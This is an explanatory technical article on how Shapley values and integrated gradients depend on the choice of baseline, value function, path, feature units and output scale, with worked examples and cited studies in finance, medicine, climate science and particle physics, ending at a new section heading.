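# How feature attributions depend on the baseline and on how features are defined

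## Features, baselines and the two main attribution methods

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing that output among the parts of the input, which might be a loan application, a photograph or a sentence. A *feature* is any part that receives its own score, such as a pixel, an image region, a word, a column in a table, or a token (the word or word fragment that a language model reads as one unit). The *attribution* is the list of scores, one per feature. Scores are positive for features that raised the output and negative for features that lowered it.

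The two main attribution methods are Shapley values and integrated gradients. Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 as a rule for sharing a group's earnings among its members. SHAP, the best-known software for computing them on machine-learning models, dates from 2017. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients, which add up a neural network's sensitivity to each feature as the input changes gradually from a reference input to the one under study.

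Financial firms rely heavily on such scores. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms already using AI use some explainability method. Some 72% use feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs, and 64% use Shapley explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for models that work on tables of data. Medical researchers use them too. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict outcomes for intensive-care patients with sepsis, and 64 of the studies reported an explainability method, most often SHAP.

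### Why an attribution needs a baseline

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, reproduces an explanation that an insurer might send to a customer. It attributes 40% of the influence on the premium to driving history, 30% to the type of vehicle and 20% to location. The customer cannot tell from this which other premium theirs is being compared with. One accident may account for most of the difference from the premium of a driver with a clean record, but for none of the difference from that of an average customer who has also had an accident. In the second case, the vehicle and location would account for the whole difference.

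Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) say in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes no sense until someone specifies what the input should have been instead. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the same requirement to how people ordinarily assign blame. When people blame an event on a cause, they have in mind a situation in which the cause was absent, usually without mentioning it.

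The *baseline* is that alternative. It can be one reference input, such as a black image or a vector of zeros, or a whole distribution of inputs, such as the past customers of a bank. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input under study and $x'$ for a single baseline. Both methods then satisfy *completeness*, the property that the scores sum to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline:

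$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. With a distribution as baseline, the average output over that distribution takes the place of $f(x')$.

The scores therefore divide up the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output on the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output itself. The scores depend on the baseline even in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient $\beta_i$ and adds up the results. Both methods give feature $i$ the score $\beta_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so a feature that equals its baseline value scores zero however large its coefficient.

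Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic, but any list of numbers with the right sum satisfies it. The two methods differ in how they choose among these lists.

### Shapley values

To compute a Shapley value, the analyst needs the model's output on parts of the input. A *coalition* is a set of features treated as present, with the rest treated as absent. The *value function* $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in coalition $S$ are present.

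Most models cannot run on an incomplete input. A credit model trained on ten columns needs ten numbers, so the value function must fill in any absent features. The simplest way is to copy them from the baseline. The value of the empty coalition is then $v(\emptyset) = f(x')$, and the value with all features present is $v(N) = f(x)$. Other value functions fill in absent features with draws from data, either independently of the present features (marginal) or conditioned on them (conditional), and these can produce different scores.

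With $n$ features in the full set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$ that lacked it, and the sum runs over every such coalition. The fraction weights each change by the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ if the features arrive one at a time in a random order. With three features, for instance, feature $i$ comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third, and each of the other two features is the only one before it in a sixth of them. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

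The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature and passes one million at 20 features. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat exact computation as generally infeasible beyond 20 features. In practice, analysts average over a sample of feature orders. For models built from decision trees, however, a specialised algorithm uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

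### "Not bad", worked in full

Suppose a sentiment model gives positive numbers to favourable text and negative numbers to unfavourable text. It outputs 0 on an empty text, −1 on "not" alone, −3 on "bad" alone and +2 on "not bad". The two words are the features and the empty text is the baseline. The words can be added to the baseline in only two orders.

| Order of arrival | Contribution of "not" | Contribution of "bad" |
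|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −1 | +3 |
| "bad", then "not" | +5 | −3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +2 | 0 |

In the upper row, "not" changes the output from 0 to −1, and "bad" then raises it to +2. In the lower row, "bad" changes the output from 0 to −3, and "not" then raises it to +2. The changes in each row sum to +2, as completeness requires, so either order alone would also give a complete attribution.

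The contribution of each word depends so strongly on the order because the model responds to the pair in a way that neither word produces alone. A *joint effect* is the part of $v$ that appears only when all members of a set of features are present. Game theorists call it a Harsanyi dividend, and much of the machine-learning literature calls it an interaction. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, give its definition by inclusion and exclusion:

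$$I(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A|-|B|}\, v(B)$$

For a pair, this means subtracting the output with each feature alone from the output with both, then adding back the output with neither, because the two subtractions remove it one time too many. For "not bad" this gives 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = +6. For three features the signs keep alternating, so the calculation is the output with all three, minus the outputs with each pair, plus the outputs with each feature alone, minus the output with none.

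For a single feature, the formula gives the solo effect, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$. The solo effects here are −1 and −3, and adding the joint effect of +6 gives the whole output of +2. In general, the effects of all non-empty sets sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

The Shapley value has a second formula in these terms:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \,:\, i \in A} \frac{I(A)}{|A|}$$

Each feature receives all of its solo effect and an equal share of every joint effect it helps produce. "Not" receives −1 + 6/2 = 2 and "bad" receives −3 + 6/2 = 0, the same numbers as before. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the rule with the idiom "raining cats and dogs". If a model responds to the phrase as a unit meaning heavy rain, each of the four words receives a quarter of that effect.

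The score of 0 for "bad" can mislead because the word's solo effect of −3 cancels its half of the +6, which is +3. Someone who saw only the score would think the word was irrelevant. Splitting the +6 equally is a convention, and other rules divide it unevenly or report it separately.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a model with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly. Because it describes the model only near the input, it can miss a feature's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature would get no credit, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at a baseline of 0.

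Their remedy is to collect gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ is the position along the line. The model receives the baseline when $\alpha$ is 0, the actual input when it is 1, and a blend of the two in between. The fraction under the integral is the gradient for feature $i$ at that point, and the integral averages it over the line. The factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from the baseline to the input. In the one-feature model, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 1, which is the whole change in output.

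Computers approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$ and adding points if the two differ. A language model takes in each token as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so the analyst adds up their scores to get one score per token.

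Integrated gradients need a model that accepts intermediate inputs. The sentiment example becomes one if each word has a dial running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with the output

$$f(a, b) = -a - 3b + 6ab$$

where $a$ is the dial for "not" and $b$ the dial for "bad". This reproduces all four outputs. Along the straight line both dials stand at $\alpha$, so the gradients are $-1 + 6\alpha$ for "not" and $-3 + 6\alpha$ for "bad". Their averages are 2 and 0, and the two methods agree.

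The two methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients attribute the entire output of 1 to it. Shapley values give each number 1/2, because raising either number alone leaves the minimum at zero. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

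A Shapley value with a single baseline also follows paths from the baseline to the input. Each path switches one feature at a time from its baseline value to its input value, and the method averages over all such paths. Shapley values therefore require the model's output on mixtures that take some features from the input and the rest from the baseline, while integrated gradients requires the model's gradients at points where every feature is the same fraction of the way from its baseline value to its input value. Either kind of point may be an *off-distribution input*, one unlike anything in the model's training data.

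### The choices left to the analyst

Nothing in either formula settles the following matters.

| Choice | What the analyst has to settle | Common options |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The input or inputs that serve as the comparison | Black image, all-zero vector, average case, sample of real cases |
| Rule for absent features | What the model receives in place of a feature outside the coalition | Baseline value, random draw from the data, draw that fits the present features |
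| Path | The route from baseline to input | Straight line, or one feature at a time averaged over all orders |
| Feature units | Where one feature ends and the next begins | Tokens or words, pixels or regions |
| Output scale | Which number to divide up | Probability, log odds, difference between two raw scores |

Changing any row can change the scores even when the model and its output stay the same. For a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, Sarpong and Commey obtain integrated gradients of (1/2, 1/2) with a baseline of (0, 0), but (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0). Zheng and colleagues note that no theory determines whether to score tokens or words, pixels or regions. If the analyst of the sentiment model treats "not bad" as one feature, it scores +2 and there is no joint effect to divide between the two words.

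Attributions also depend on the output scale, which is easy to overlook and varies between papers. Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for outputs between 0 and 1, while Zheng and colleagues use log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an answer and the probability of its opposite. Suppose the sentiment model's four numbers are log odds that a text is favourable. The probabilities are then 0.50 for the empty text, 0.27 for "not", 0.05 for "bad" and 0.88 for "not bad". Shapley values computed on these probabilities are about 0.30 for "not" and 0.08 for "bad", so "bad" has a favourable influence on the probability scale although it had none on the log-odds scale.

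A study can at least state its settings. For example, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) uses integrated gradients to find which prompt tokens lead small language models to classify a prompt as a test. It specifies a zero embedding as the baseline and the difference between two raw output scores as the target.

Given a value function $v$, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the scores sum to the total; interchangeable features score the same; a feature that never changes $v$ scores zero; and if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Defenders of Shapley values often cite this uniqueness theorem. Il Idrissi and colleagues reply that the conditions govern only the step from $v$ to the scores and place no restriction on $v$ itself, and that no method of dividing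 the total can repair a badly chosen value function. This seems right, and it applies to the first two rows of the table as well as the last two, since the baseline, the filling rule, the units and the scale all enter through $v$.

The argument for the straight line also depends on considering only single paths. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and identical values. They add that averages over several paths can also do this, and the Shapley average does.

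### Three things the scores might track

Whether a set of choices is good depends on what the scores are for. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast two users. A biologist trains a model to predict how leukaemia samples respond to a drug, and wants to know which genes carry information about the response. The particular model matters little to the biologist, since many others would have fitted the measurements equally well. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which entries on the form counted against them in the bank's model, and has no interest in other models.

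The biologist wants scores that reflect the data, while the applicant wants scores that reflect the model's input-output function, meaning the outputs it would produce for any form one might submit. These scores differ whenever features are correlated. If postcode is correlated with income and the bank's model uses only income, postcode helps predict the model's decisions, but changing the postcode on the form has no effect on them.

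A third possible target is the internal computation, the sequence of steps by which a network gets from input to output. Two networks can share an input-output function and differ inside. Sundararajan and colleagues construct a pair of this kind from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

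$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

One network subtracts 1 after the inner unit and the other before it, but their outputs agree on every input. On the input (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Shapley values that replace missing features with their baseline values are also 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because neither method can distinguish networks whose outputs always agree.

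Sundararajan and colleagues count this property, which they call implementation invariance, as a virtue because the scores should not depend on which of several equivalent networks training produced. That is sensible for the applicant, but it is a limitation for an engineer who wants to know how the network works. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that they have not addressed the logic the network uses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make a similar distinction for regulators between explaining why a model gave an output and understanding its inner workings.

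Unlike most questions about causes, questions about the function and the internal computation can be answered by experiment. A trained model is a mechanism, and anyone with access to it can carry out an *intervention*, which means setting a variable to a chosen value while leaving the rest of the mechanism unchanged. Janzing and colleagues sharply distinguish causation in the model from causation in the world. It is hard for economists to determine whether higher income makes people repay their loans, but changing the income entered into a bank's model and running it again shows how the model uses income. With access to the network's internals, the same kind of experiment works on a single unit or layer.

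An attribution is *faithful* if it agrees with what the model does when someone changes its inputs or parts. Faithfulness has to be judged against a particular change. For example, deleting "bad" from "not bad" moves the sentiment model's output from +2 to −1, although the Shapley value of "bad" is 0.

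## How the reference baseline changes integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline for integrated gradients to have an output close to zero and to carry no signal. They added the second condition because a misleading baseline can meet the first. For example, tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". If that image were the baseline for an elephant picture, the attributions would partly reflect the altered microscope.

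Many baselines can meet both conditions. For example, suppose a model computes a shop's revenue as price times quantity sold, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. At a price of 2 and a quantity of 3, the revenue is 6. Revenue is zero whenever the shop sells nothing, so the baselines (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0) all have an output of zero. A price of 0 is no more neutral than a price of 1 or 3, so the "no signal" condition does not determine which one to use.

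The gradient for price is the quantity, and the gradient for quantity is the price. Both change at a steady rate along the straight line from baseline to input, so each averages out at the midpoint of its two end values:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (x_1 - x'_1)\,\frac{x_2 + x'_2}{2} \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (x_2 - x'_2)\,\frac{x_1 + x'_1}{2}$$

| Baseline | Change in price | Average gradient for price | Score of price | Change in quantity | Average gradient for quantity | Score of quantity |
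|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (3, 0) | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The scores in each row sum to 6. The price score varies only because the factor "input minus baseline" varies, since the average gradient for price is 1.5 in every row. Quantity always rises by 3, but its score is larger in the lower rows because the line from baseline to input runs through higher prices, where each extra sale is worth more. In most models, a new baseline changes both the factor and the region that the line crosses.

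The score of −1.5 is negative because the shop's price is below the baseline price. A higher price raises revenue everywhere on that line, so the gradient for price is never negative there. A negative score therefore does not mean that raising the feature would lower the output.

### Features that match the baseline

With a baseline of (2, 0), price scores 0 and quantity scores 6, even though halving the price would halve the revenue. As in a linear model, a feature that equals its baseline value scores zero, because the factor in front of the integral is zero.

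In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) applied integrated gradients to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black image as the baseline, the attribution map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour likewise leaves out the parts of that colour. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, also warns that regions matching a constant baseline can score low even when they are important. Calm water usually looks dark on radar, so a flooded area could score low with a black baseline.

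The same problem occurs with data other than images. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient has a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal, and the analyst uses a baseline of zeros. Blood sugar gets an attribution of 0 because it equals the baseline, so the explanation omits the patient's most dangerous reading.

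A feature can also score zero even when it differs from the baseline. Suppose the model's risk score is $(s-5)^2$, where $s$ is blood sugar and 5 is a healthy level. The risk is 25 both at the baseline of 0 and at a dangerously high level of 10, so blood sugar gets an attribution of 0 for a patient at 10. The gradients are negative between 0 and 5 and positive between 5 and 10, and they cancel. With a baseline of 5, blood sugar gets an attribution of 25 for the same patient.

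Integrated gradients gives no credit to a feature whose value equals the baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this is part of the purpose of a baseline, since a missing feature should get no credit. It becomes a problem when the baseline value is itself a meaningful measurement, such as a blood sugar of 0.

### Single baselines for images

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the black image, and Sturmfels and colleagues compare the main ones.

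| Baseline | Assumption | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black, or another single colour | One colour can stand for missing content | Parts of the object in that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance: every pixel takes the permitted value farthest from its own | The baseline should differ from the input everywhere | It contains a great deal of information about the input |
| Blurred copy of the input | Missing information means missing detail | Smooth areas score low because blurring hardly changes them |
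| Uniform noise: a random value for every pixel | Every value is equally plausible for a missing pixel | Some random values match the input by chance, and those pixels score close to zero |
| Gaussian noise centred on the input | A missing pixel would have been close to its actual value | Chance matches again, and the noise ignores the correlation between neighbouring pixels |

The maximum-distance baseline keeps integrated gradients from ignoring pixels that match the baseline, but it no longer represents the absence of features. For a white cup on a black table, the baseline is a black cup on a white table. The scores then explain why the network responds differently to the two pictures. This comparison is legitimate, but few users would have it in mind.

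Sundararajan and colleagues accept both black and noise images as free of signal, and note that black may produce cleaner pictures of edges. This is a reason to prefer black for display, but it does not show that the network relies on edges, because a black baseline also gives more weight to bright pixels just because they are far from black.

### Baselines on which the model is undecided

All the baselines in the table rest on a person's idea of what an empty picture looks like. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that an input which looks empty to a person may be informative to the model. For a classifier that separates black images from white ones, a black image is a clear example of one class. Tan's alternative is the input on which the model is least certain:

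$$x' = \arg\max_x \; H\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\bigr)$$

The softmax function turns the model's raw scores into class probabilities. The entropy $H$ measures how evenly they are spread, and is highest when all classes are equally likely. The search for a baseline starts from some input and adjusts it step by step to raise the entropy. One search per model is enough, since the baseline does not depend on the input being explained.

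Tan tested the idea on artificial tables in which only some columns determined the label, so the correct explanation was known. Among constant baselines, which have the same value in every column, the ones closest to maximum entropy gave scores closest to that explanation. No correct explanation was available for the MNIST handwritten digits, so Tan combined the maps of several attribution methods as a substitute. The best constant baselines again tended to lie near maximum entropy, though less closely. The MNIST result is weaker evidence because the combined methods may share errors.

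A maximum-entropy baseline has two further weaknesses. Many different inputs may leave a model equally undecided, so the search can produce different baselines. An image produced by optimising a network's output may also contain structure that no person would notice. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same objection to the doctored microscope.

Choosing a baseline that makes all classes equally likely can conflict with the advice to choose one whose output is near zero. With two classes, each has a probability of 0.5, which is far from zero, although with 1,000 classes each probability is only 0.001. The conflict in the two-class case disappears on the log-odds scale, where a probability of 0.5 becomes 0. Whether a baseline counts as neutral can therefore depend on the output scale.

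Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, also want the model to be undecided at the baseline, but they choose a separate baseline for each input. It should be the closest point to the input that lies within the range of the data and on the boundary between two classes, where both have a probability of 0.5. Their search algorithm starts from a data point and moves towards a randomly chosen example of whichever class is currently less likely, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches 0.5.

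They tried integrated gradients on synthetic data, including simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information about the class. Baselines that met their conditions gave only positive scores. In a two-feature example, a baseline outside the data gave a mixture of positive and negative scores for the same class, as did a random baseline for the brain images.

The geometry largely guarantees the positive scores, so they are not evidence that these baselines are better. The shortest line from an input to the boundary meets it at a right angle, which is also the direction of the gradient there. Moving along that line from the boundary to the input changes every feature in the direction that favours the predicted class. For example, suppose the model is $f = x_1 + x_2$, the boundary is $f = 0$, and the input is (3, −1). The closest boundary point, (2, −2), gives scores of (1,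 1), while (0, 0), which is also on the boundary, gives (3, −1). The scores from the closest point don't show that $x_2$ lowers the output compared with a value of zero. In any linear model with this kind of baseline, the scores are proportional to the squared coefficients, so every input receives the same percentage breakdown.

Morasso and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and advise users to inspect the average gradients and the differences from the baseline separately so that the direction of each effect stays visible. They also warn against lines from the baseline to the input that cross the boundary, and regard the resulting scores as meaningless. "Meaningless" is too strong, because the scores still add up to the difference in output and reflect real changes in the model's response along the line. But the scores are harder to interpret, because they combine responses from two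 or more parts of the boundary.

It is unclear how often changing the baseline reverses the signs of attributions in realistic models. Sarpong and Commey credit Sturmfels and colleagues with showing that a zero baseline and a mean baseline can disagree on the sign of most features, but the 2020 article by Sturmfels and colleagues does not report this result. Its maps plot absolute values, which hide signs, and it does not count sign reversals. The revenue example and the synthetic data show that reversals can happen, but not that they affect most features in an image network.

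### Averaging over many baselines

Instead of looking for one neutral input, an analyst can compare the input with many others and average the results. This is *expected gradients*, a method that Sturmfels and colleagues credit to Erion and colleagues. If $D$ is the distribution of baselines, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

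To estimate it, a computer draws a baseline at random from $D$, picks a random point on the line from that baseline to the input, and multiplies the gradient there by the input minus the baseline. It averages the results over many draws.

Training examples are the usual choice for $D$. Using them avoids having to invent an empty input, and a black pixel no longer automatically scores zero, because most of the sampled photographs are not black at that position. The estimate needs more samples than integrated gradients with one baseline to reach the same accuracy. The blends along the lines may also be off-distribution, since a mixture of two photographs looks like a double exposure.

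The blind spot remains after averaging over baselines. In the revenue model, suppose the baselines (1, 0) and (3, 0) are equally likely. The price of 2 is halfway between the two baseline prices, so price scores 1.5 against the first baseline and −1.5 against the second. Its expected-gradients score is therefore 0, while quantity scores 6. In a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average over $D$, so any feature at its average scores zero. To tell whether a feature with a zero score never mattered or mattered in opposite directions, a user has to look at the scores before averaging.

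Averaging the scores from several baselines can give a different result from averaging the baselines first. For $f = x^2$ and an input of 2, the baselines −1 and 1 each give a score of 3, so the average score is 3. The mean of the two baselines is 0, which gives a score of 4. The mean baseline may also be an odd input. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean of a large collection of photographs is a uniform grey image.

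The analyst then chooses $D$ instead of $x'$. For example, a bank could compare a rejected applicant with all past applicants or only with successful ones.

### Zero embeddings for text

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. The common baseline replaces every token's embedding with a vector of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. They concede that it is not a valid input, because no token has that embedding. The points between zero and a real embedding generally do not correspond to tokens either.

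With a baseline of zeros, the factor "input minus baseline" is the embedding itself, so a token with a short vector tends to get a smaller score. That is reasonable if the vector is short because the word is unimportant. But a rare word may have a short vector because training seldom adjusted it, and the word could still determine the output in the one sentence where it appears.

The analyst must also decide which tokens to zero. In their translation experiment, Sundararajan and colleagues zeroed everything except the markers for the start and end of the sentence. Because the markers were the same in the input and the baseline, they received zero attribution, and the words' attributions added up to the whole difference in output. Analysts can also represent absence by deleting words or replacing them with a mask token, but these methods have their own difficulties.

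### The path and the coding of features

Two analysts can agree on the baseline and still get different scores if they take different routes from it to the input. For the model $f = x_1 x_2^2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), both features equal $\alpha$ at every point on the straight line. The gradients there are $\alpha^2$ for $x_1$ and $2\alpha^2$ for $x_2$, so integrated gradients are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{3} \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \frac{2}{3}$$

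Shapley values with the same baseline are (1/2, 1/2), because the output stays at zero until both features are present.

If the data contain $z = x_2^2$ in place of $x_2$, the model becomes $f = x_1 z$. It gives the same output for every case, and the baseline and the input are still (0, 0) and (1, 1). Integrated gradients change to (1/2, 1/2), while the Shapley values stay the same.

The new coding bends the integration path. A straight line in $x_1$ and $z$ passes through the point where both are 0.25, and $x_2$ is 0.5 there. The straight line in the original coding does not pass through $x_1 = 0.25$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. Shapley values do not change, because they use only the baseline and input values of each feature.

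The same feature is often recorded on different scales. One bank may record income in pounds and another may record its logarithm. Halfway along the path from a baseline of £10,000 to an applicant's £90,000, income is £50,000 on the pound scale and £30,000 on the log scale. If the model also depends on other features that change along the path, integrated gradients can differ even when the two banks make identical decisions.

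Rescaling or shifting a feature does not change its attribution as long as the baseline changes in the same way. If the analyst multiplies a feature by 100, its difference from the baseline becomes 100 times larger and its gradient 100 times smaller, so their product stays the same. Adding a constant to both the input and the baseline changes neither quantity. But the attribution can change if the data are shifted and the baseline stays at zero. Tan repeated a test from earlier research that adds the same amount to every pixel and adjusts the network's first layer so that its outputs do not change. With the baseline fixed at zero, integrated gradients gave a different map. When Tan shifted the baseline by the same amount as the pixels, the original map returned.

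Some researchers bend the path deliberately, because a straight line can spend most of its length where the output barely changes. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, show an image for which a network's raw score climbs from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the line. Integrated gradients nevertheless give equal weight to gradients from the other four fifths, and in their examples those gradients add visible noise. Several methods try to reduce it:

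- Left-IG stops once the output has reached 90% of its final value.
- Guided integrated gradients choose a route according to the gradients along the way. Sarpong and Commey note that features with identical roles may then score differently.
- Blur integrated gradients start from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpen it, which changes the baseline as well as the path.
- Integrated decision gradients, the method of Walker and colleagues, keep the straight line but multiply each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point.

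Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives a complete attribution, since the sum depends only on the two ends. Reweighting the gradients can break this property. For the revenue model with a baseline of (0, 0), the formula for integrated decision gradients gives 24 to each feature, so the attributions total 48 when the output is 6. Walker and colleagues state that their method keeps the formal properties of integrated gradients, but in this case its scores can only serve as relative weights.

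### Effects in climate science and particle physics

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, measured how the baseline changes the attributions for a network that estimates the underlying global temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. They used 80 runs of a climate model, which share the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences but differ in their natural fluctuations. The network had to ignore these fluctuations and estimate the average temperature over all the runs from a single run's map. For a map of 2022 it estimated 15.4°C, almost exactly right. They explained this estimate with four baselines.

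| Baseline map | Output on the baseline | Difference to divide | Where the largest scores fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

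The zero baseline needed a colour scale five times as wide as the others. It also changed which regions stand out: the Himalayas do in the comparison with 1850–1880 but not in the comparison with zero, and much of the deep tropics shows the opposite pattern. The zero baseline follows the advice to pick a baseline whose output is near zero, but a world at 0°C everywhere is an extreme climate that does not appear in the data. If the maps had been in kelvin, a baseline of zeros would have meant absolute zero.

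Some of the low scores are informative about the network because the input differs greatly from the baseline, unlike a black pixel on a black baseline. The polar regions warmed strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022 but scored close to zero, so the network must respond weakly to temperatures there. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that polar temperatures fluctuate too much to be a reliable guide to the global trend. The scores also did not highlight the strong El Niño pattern in the 2025 map, which is a natural fluctuation in the tropical Pacific.

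Mamalakis and colleagues also ran Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks. With the same baseline, it produced nearly the same maps as integrated gradients, probably because the network was small and close to linear. The choice of baseline therefore mattered far more here than the choice between the two methods. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that researchers who compare methods with different baselines may mistake the effect of the baseline for a disagreement between methods.

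This can happen without anyone choosing a baseline, since some methods have one built in. Input × gradient multiplies each feature's value by its gradient at the input, which implies a comparison with zero. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, studied such methods on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for a simplified, chaotic flow of heated fluid. They trained a network to forecast the system a short time ahead. Because the equations are known exactly, they could also calculate each type of explanation for a network that had learned the physics perfectly.

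Methods with a built-in reference formed one group, and integrated gradients and Shapley values, both with the average state as the baseline, formed another. Excluding one variant that discards negative contributions, the sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the physical calculation for their own group. With the other group's calculation, the correlations were only 0.19 to 0.33, and 65% to 76% of the signs agreed. The groups also use different formulas, so these gaps do not measure the effect of the baseline alone.

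Higgs and colleagues warn that the meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the data are scaled. In the system's original units, zero is a state that the chaotic motion never visits. Many analysts standardise their data before training by subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its spread, which makes zero the average state. This routine step can therefore change the state that inputs are compared with, even though the baseline is still set to zero in the software.

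In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) tested whether a better-chosen baseline helps find more useful features in particle physics data. Their network separates simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from ten kinds of ordinary background collision. A baseline of all zeros makes little sense for these data, because some quantities cannot be zero and an angle of zero is a specific direction rather than a missing one. They compared the zero baseline with an average over 200 background events, 20 of each kind, and with a version of that average weighted by how often each kind occurs.

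The total sideways momentum of the collision products ranked first with all three baselines, but the other rankings differed. Physicists expect the momentum of the detected lepton (a particle such as an electron) and the missing energy to be high for the new quark, but neither was among the top features with the zero baseline. The masses of individual particle jets do little to separate the quark from the background, yet they ranked in the top five with the zero baseline and the unweighted average. They ranked much lower with the weighted average.

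Bardhan and colleagues then trained new networks using only the highest-ranked features from each list. With fewer than about 15 features, the lists from the two averaged baselines gave better accuracy. With more features, the choice of list made little difference. This is good evidence that background events are a better baseline for selecting features, but weaker evidence about which features the original network relied on, because a new network may succeed with features that the original one hardly used. When they removed features from the original network instead, they found no clear pattern, which they attribute to the many features with overlapping information.

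## What it means for a feature to be absent in a Shapley attribution

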